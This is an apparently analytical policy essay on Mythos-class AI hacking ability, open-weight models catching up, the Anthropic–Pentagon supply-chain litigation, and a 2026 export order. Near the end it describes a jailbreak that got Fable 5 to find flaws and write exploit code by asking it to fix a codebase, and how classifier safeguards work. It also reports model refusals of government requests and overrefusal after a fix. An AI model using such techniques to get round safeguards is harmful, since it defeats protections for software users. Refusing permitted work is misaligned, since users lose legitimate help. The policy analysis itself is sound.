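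With ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could be luck. Average progress is better evidence. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models by July. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found Kimi K3 much more reliable than earlier open models but recorded no successes on the company's hardest set of tasks.

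Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai gave the model an ExploitBench score of 54%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. Z.ai benefits from a high score, but its figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the one AISI and CAISI measured. GLM-5.3 was therefore about halfway between Kimi K3 and the American leaders. Based on Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months, it was level with the closed models of January or February, just before Mythos Preview.

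The prediction was right about the direction but too early about the date. An open-weight model repeated Mythos Preview's best-known feat before August, but unreliably. No open-weight model up to GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview in published tests of exploiting flaws, where its lead was largest. Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk in June that the company would reach the level of Mythos before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

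Even a weaker open model matters to defenders, because it is cheap to run and nobody can withdraw it. AISI estimated that one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for similar closed models. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

### Who can keep it secure?

Anthropic's record offers some support for the claim that companies cannot keep dangerous models secure. Just Security notes that reports emerged in April, within weeks of the announcement, that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models. This was a serious failure for a company that had restricted the model because it was dangerous. Theft of the weights would have been worse, since a company can cut off an intruder who uses a model on its servers but cannot recall a stolen copy.

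A rival may not need the weights, because it can use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using this method to copy Anthropic's Fable, a model of the Mythos class that refuses many questions about hacking. The Decoder suggests that these refusals could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on cyber ones. Anthropic's filters blocked the most dangerous answers, so a copy would have had few of them to learn from. If the accusation and the explanation are both correct, a private company's safeguards failed to prevent copying but slowed the spread of the hacking ability that worried governments most.

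In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht expects few officials to be satisfied with such partial success. A company can usually say only that a safeguard will hold for a time or fail rarely, and an intelligence agency that has to plan for the worst case will want more.

But intelligence agencies cannot promise more. Wartime secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and that May the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread through hospitals and companies around the world. Some public bodies are also poorly equipped for the work. *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026), by former White House AI adviser Dean Ball, put CAISI's budget at less than $10 million and reported that the White House had dismissed its new director because he came from Anthropic. Ball doubted that any US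 agency could handle the testing alone. Governments may well guard a secret better than an average software firm does, but the evidence doesn't show that they can guard a frontier model well enough to settle who should hold it.

### Safe weights and safe software

Even if the state could keep the weights perfectly safe, it would not follow that the state should hold the model, because people outside the government need it to make their software safer. Ball's argument rests on incentives. A company that maintains software almost always wants to find and fix its flaws, while a government may want to keep a flaw secret so that its spies can use it. Ball calls governments the only fully legitimate actors with a reason to want the world's software less secure.

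The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Ball says no other country with major hacking abilities is known to have one. The process still lets agencies keep some flaws secret. By searching its own products with Mythos Preview, Microsoft might find and fix one that the NSA was using. Ball would accept that loss because customers everywhere would be safer and foreign spies might have been using the same flaw.

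The NSA's reported use of Anthropic's model is a concrete example of this conflict. Someone who regards spying on China as more urgent can reasonably weigh the matter differently, and Ball wants his government to have strong offensive abilities. But that is a judgement about priorities, and the claim that the capability will exist anyway does not support it.

### What a short lag means for policy

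If a capability spreads within a year, one company's refusal to build it adds little safety. Rivals soon develop the same capability, and defenders lose the warning they would have had from an early, restricted model. This is the strongest support the Mythos case offers for the argument that the capability would exist anyway, and it justifies building the model rather than handing it to the state.

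The same haste makes early access for defenders more valuable. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time, in which people with the best closed models can repair their systems before others can download a similar tool without safeguards. After a flaw is found, someone has to write the repair, and every hospital and factory that runs the software has to install it. The US government nevertheless shortened that time for many defenders. Ball reports that Anthropic asked to offer Mythos Preview to a somewhat larger group of infrastructure providers and that the White House refused, without a formal process or any particular legal authority. Officials may have feared that a larger group would leak more, a plausible concern after the intrusion in April. On October 6, six months after the first announcement, Anthropic opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualify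 under one of three levels of access.

Ball would build the lag into the rules. Officials would set a level of hacking ability above which a developer must delay a model's public release, and that level could not be lower than the ability of the best open-weight model in the world. Each time a better open model appeared, the level would rise. American companies would therefore never have to hold back what anyone could already download. But foreign developers would partly decide how much risk American rules allow, and a closed model can be easier to use, and so more dangerous in practice, than an open one with the same score.

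If the US government had taken exclusive control of Mythos Preview on April 7, GPT-5.5 would have ended that monopoly within weeks unless the order also covered OpenAI. An order covering every American company would still not have covered Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The argument that the capability would exist anyway supports state control only if the capability spreads fast enough to make private restraint pointless but slowly enough to make state possession worthwhile.

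### Can a state stay ahead, or slow the spread?

A supporter of state control can answer that a few months matter a great deal. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind the best can complete tasks about 35% to 55% as long. The April models exceeded that trend, so the practical gap may be larger.

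The leading models have also continued to improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a simulated network with security measures that "The Last Ones" lacked. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

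A state with first use of every new frontier model could therefore keep a lasting lead over its rivals, even though each ability soon spread. That lead may be enough for espionage or war. It would help a hospital less, because the hospital is in danger once an attacker's model can break into its old software, even if the government's model is much better. The state would also have to secure first use of each new model from every leading developer, which is a much larger power than taking over one dangerous system.

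The other answer is that governments can lengthen the lag. Just Security points to advanced chips, which a handful of firms make and a few cloud companies rent out. Leicht goes further, arguing that a state lockdown of AI could last. He regards encryption as an exception because it was too hard to grasp, whereas AI depends on large data centres and the government's goodwill. A government that controlled chips and software could also use its own advanced models to watch for competing projects and extend its lead over them.

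The Chinese models show how hard it would be to block the capability by restricting chips or new models. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot AI had access to advanced Nvidia chips despite American export controls. Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. GLM-5.2 was already public, so a limit on new models alone would not have covered the improvement, although Z.ai still needed more computing power to make it.

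The lag also depends on laboratories' decisions to publish, which can change. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to do more safety work. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, says that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Two weeks is very little, but it means that the laboratories setting the pace of open release accept some reason to wait. Washington might lengthen the lag more by persuading them, or their government, than by tightening its control over Anthropic.

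Leicht expects the lockdown to grow out of informal requests that companies are afraid to refuse, and he fears that it would leave intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees in control of frontier AI. He thinks the security case is too strong to defeat, so he wants to divide the resulting power. Civilian agencies would keep a role beside the NSA, Congress would pass at least a minimal law, and independent evaluators would test the models. Ball also wants private testing bodies under public supervision, and discloses his affiliation with Fathom, a group that works on legislation to create them. Such bodies could check a government's claims about a model only if they could see the evidence, and the NSA's tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified.

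## Anthropic against the Pentagon: who sets the limits on use

Anthropic and the government were already in court when the White House refused to let the company share Mythos Preview more widely. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allows. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence work. A federal judge in California struck down one version of that finding in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

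### "All lawful uses" and two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the dispute began, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its usage policy allowed activities that Anthropic prohibited for commercial customers, including offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

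Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that three other American AI companies received contracts of the same size that month.

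In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a new contract term, "all lawful uses", which would let it and its contractors use the model for anything the law permits, with no limits set by the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have required an exception to a general policy.

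Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, given how serious a mistake would be. A supplier usually knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, though this objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". An agency can lawfully gather many scattered pieces of information about a person, but combining them used to take so much work that most people were protected. A model can do that work for millions of people at once. If Amodei is right, a promise to obey the law offers little protection against this kind of surveillance until Congress changes the law.

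Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei by email from December 2025. He asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

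That act mainly lets the government put its own orders first. When the Pentagon gives a contract a priority rating, the supplier must normally accept it and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined, and its managers can be jailed for up to a year. In return, the act protects the company from claims by customers whose deliveries are late. The president can also direct how companies allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and officials can demand information.

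It is unclear how far these powers would have applied to Anthropic. The company already made Claude Gov, so an order to keep supplying it would have been fairly ordinary, but Hegseth wanted it on different terms. The regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, and that no supplier may use it to restrict how the armed forces fight. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend, because a supplier may also reject an order for something it does not sell. The Pentagon issued neither order, so no court had to decide these questions.

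Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They are partly compatible, because an army can depend on a product and distrust its maker, and the dependence makes the distrust more serious. But officials who feared sabotage would presumably have wanted Claude out of their systems quickly, and Hegseth instead ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. In April, other officials began discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

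### The bans and the designations

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that it could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to replace it and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition.

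Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

On March 4 Anthropic received letters notifying it of designations under two separate laws. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic says that the determination behind one of them, dated March 3, did not reach it until March 19. The written case was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or back doors. He also wrote that the risk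 had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said that the two sides were "very close".

Agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs stopped using Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in total 2026 revenue.

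### The California ruling

On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26 Lin suspended the measures at issue in the California case, and she issued her final ruling on August 27.

Lin began with free speech. A company that claims First Amendment retaliation must show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that a contract negotiation involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had also argued in public about how the military should use AI. The government did not contest that its response would deter an ordinary person. Lin relied mainly on what officials had written for evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and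 "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum treated the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply chain risk until Hegseth raised the possibility after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have prevented the government's action, which made it harder to argue that the refusal to sign was the cause.

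Governments have more freedom to respond to the speech of their contractors than to that of ordinary citizens. Lin held that the Pentagon could not rely on this freedom because the measures went well beyond what a customer can do, and that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test for contractors.

Her second ground was due process. She held that the Fifth Amendment required the government to hear Anthropic before it acted, because the risk of a mistake was serious and officials had shown no urgency that justified acting first.

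The third ground was the law behind the designation, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it in 2010, fearing that globalised technology supply chains left the Pentagon open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a source from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions named foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements as adversaries. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition.

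She also held that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure. Before excluding a company, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain the decision to Congress. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the letters to Congress described any alternative that officials had considered. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors but called them harmless. Section 3252 also did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

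The technical evidence also helped Anthropic. The company presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, alter or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed model does not change until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. By the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a back door. It accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

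Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it was free to choose another vendor. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under this law takes its case directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, three judges there declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reasoning. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military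 conflict.

On September 25, the same D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Katsas first had to decide whether Anthropic's conduct could count as a supply chain risk. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant hostile acts. Katsas replied that people can manipulate something without bad intent, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulated its design and so fell within the law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says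 Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the test under the law is what a company does.

The majority then asked whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk, and found "ample support". Anthropic acknowledged that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing some things government users asked for. In California the government had pointed to one such case from 2025, when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Lin gave it little weight because the agency was using the commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

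The judges in Washington also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's inference that, since Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a vital defence system would "fail to engage". This reasoning did not depend on a back door, because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

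Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company that it was excluded and why, and had let it contest the decision afterwards. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy.

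Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, which differs from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She had already called the Pentagon's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

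Henderson's objection is serious because every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent would also meet the majority's definition. The majority can answer that the definition is only the first requirement, since the secretary must also find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But judges defer heavily to the Pentagon on those questions. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes the government's lawyers reminding the judges that deference is "at its apex" for predictions about national security.

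### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Can good-faith restrictions count? | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for the designation | Struck down, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

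Huamani reports that the majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case. A court could hold, without contradicting itself, that Anthropic was not an adversary but did manipulate Claude in the broad sense.

The courts disagreed about free speech after reviewing different measures. Lin had more to consider, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Those measures looked like punishment because they did nothing to make Pentagon systems safer. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which is much closer to an ordinary purchasing decision. The wording of the statutes does not explain the disagreement, since the same First Amendment applied in both courts.

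The evidence of motive was also mixed. Hegseth had required the disputed term from every AI supplier in January, and his ultimatum allowed Anthropic to avoid the threatened consequences by signing. Both facts support the majority. His announcement on February 27 focused on the company's attitude and ideology, which supports Lin. A supplier that had quietly refused the term would have been a useful comparison, but Hegseth said that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns.

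In practice the Pentagon got most of what it needed. It can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. But the California ruling freed other agencies to use Anthropic's products, and contractors can still use them in work unrelated to the Pentagon. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that officials could now use the 2018 act against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

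### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor, and that it ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The company also says that Hegseth bypassed the act's rules on notice and response, and that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process. The majority had called the procedural failings harmless on the grounds that hearing Anthropic first would not have changed the secretary's mind. That reasoning weakens the duty to listen most for officials who have already made a firm decision.

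*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threats it had in mind point the other way. On November 18, the government asked the full court not to rehear the case, arguing that it raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

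In California, the government had appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. By October 12 there had been no further action on her final judgment, according to the National Law Review.

### Should a company have a veto?

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or who should make that choice. In *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who compared AI with nuclear weapons, argues that an elected government cannot leave a veto over its military to a company's chief executive. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but voters cannot remove Amodei. The nuclear comparison adds to the argument because, if AI becomes as important to military power as Anthropic expects, a state that let the company decide which lawful operations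 could use its AI would be sharing control of its own defence.

The Pentagon's case is more practical. A commander has to know before an operation begins that a system will do what it is asked. Limits such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are imprecise, and somebody has to decide doubtful cases, possibly within minutes. Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another supplier, the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Still, an officer who had heard about the conversation could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic would object next time.

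Training makes the worry harder to dismiss because a model's tendency to refuse, unlike a contract, which can be read in advance, may show up only in circumstances that nobody tested. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. Thayer (2026) responds similarly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in Washington.

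Anthropic's defenders reply that a supplier may decline a sale. Refusing to provide a service for two purposes is a weak veto, because the government can still pursue both with someone else's product. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. The Pentagon also had alternatives. Harris and Cho report that by May 1 it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. The defenders' argument would be much weaker if only one company could supply a capability, as Anthropic briefly could with Mythos Preview. It is also weaker once a military has built a product into its operations, because replacing it takes months.

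Thompson's argument also assumes that the law reflects what voters want, but on AI surveillance it may reflect only what legislators could imagine decades ago. Raul, who signed a brief for Anthropic, calls on Congress in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (2026) to set rules for military and intelligence uses of AI. Noah Smith, an economics writer, has asked why, if AI is a weapon, the government does not regulate it like one. Legislation would meet Thompson's objection better than a company's usage policy, because elected representatives would write the limits. But it could take years, and Congress might well choose looser limits than Anthropic's. MeriTalk reports in *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* that the Congressional Research Service gave legislators the options of increasing oversight, passing new legislation or waiting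 for the courts.

The strongest objection to the government's position is that punishing a supplier is different from choosing another one. Even if Thompson is right that the Pentagon must have the final say over operations, it could have secured that by ending the contract, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, draws this distinction and joined a brief supporting Anthropic. The argument about operations justifies keeping Claude out of systems where a refusal could lead to deaths, but it doesn't justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude or forbidding a contractor from using it in civilian work.

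Former officials made up a large part of the company's support. Former senior national security officials, former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), Panetta and other former officials asked the full court in October to rehear the case. One of the supporters' arguments was that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. Their backing shows that some people who have run military and intelligence agencies do not regard a supplier's limits as a threat, though it does not settle the legal question.

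### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions about people.

Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses even where the law allowed them, while OpenAI's published contract terms mostly referred to existing law and policy. Those terms barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those standards as of signing, so later policy changes would not loosen them. But the contract shared any gaps in the existing rules. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and within days OpenAI announced an added clause against the intentional domestic surveillance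 of Americans.

OpenAI also said that under the agreement it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Anthropic had no filter that could block requests to Claude Gov, and the one tool that monitored the model could not intervene and did not report to the company. OpenAI conceded more in writing than Anthropic did but, unless Amodei was right that its safeguards were for show, kept more practical ability to stop a use it objected to. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a model would refuse an order at a critical moment, it should have worried at least as much about OpenAI's filters as about Anthropic's contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", a future secretary who fell out with OpenAI could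 cite those filters as a supply chain risk.

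## The June 2026 export order and pre-release review

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models on its own terms, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted who else could use them. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test their strongest models before release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, Commerce issued an order that, unlike the testing program, was compulsory. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

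### The order of June 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, blocks many requests about hacking. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing.

The order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order took effect immediately, which left Anthropic no time to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

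The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which was a Glasswing partner and an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it.

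### Export law applied to a model

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis, because it is the Commerce Department's main authority over goods with both civilian and military uses. Under that act, the department can privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June letter applied to all foreigners worldwide, and to models that no export rule had previously covered.

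The order could reach people inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule. American regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. A company that shows a restricted chip design to an Indian engineer in California has, in law, exported it to India. Permanent residents do not normally count as foreigners under this rule, though Anthropic's description of the order mentions no such exception. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. It warns customers that indirect access may also count, for example when an office tool passes a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

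The legal theory is doubtful on two points. Regulators wrote the deemed-export rule for things like blueprints and source code, but Fable 5 users receive answers and never see the weights. Commerce could argue that some answers, such as a working attack program, are themselves controlled technology, though most clearly are not. If the department relied on its power over weapons of mass destruction, it would also have to explain how a technique for finding software flaws relates to those weapons. Anthropic complied at once, and the order ended before any court ruled on either point.

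### A narrow jailbreak

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was too minor to justify recalling a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The model's most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model when they detect a potentially harmful request or answer. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin. A more serious one unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique reached only the safety margin and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

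The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of them. If so, the foreigners whom the order barred from using Fable 5 could do the same work with models the order did not cover, including a Chinese one. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so treating a narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

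These tests come from the company that had the most to lose, and they address only part of the concern. Officials may have worried less about the flaws Amazon found than about the model behind the safeguards, which has all the hacking ability of Mythos 5. If one team could get around the classifiers, another might get further, and the performance of weaker models does not rule that out. But the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, in an exercise that Anthropic says took participants thousands of hours in total. Officials did not publicly explain why one report outweighed that work.

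Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The figure doesn't measure how well the model would resist other techniques. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports user complaints that the restored model restricted coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

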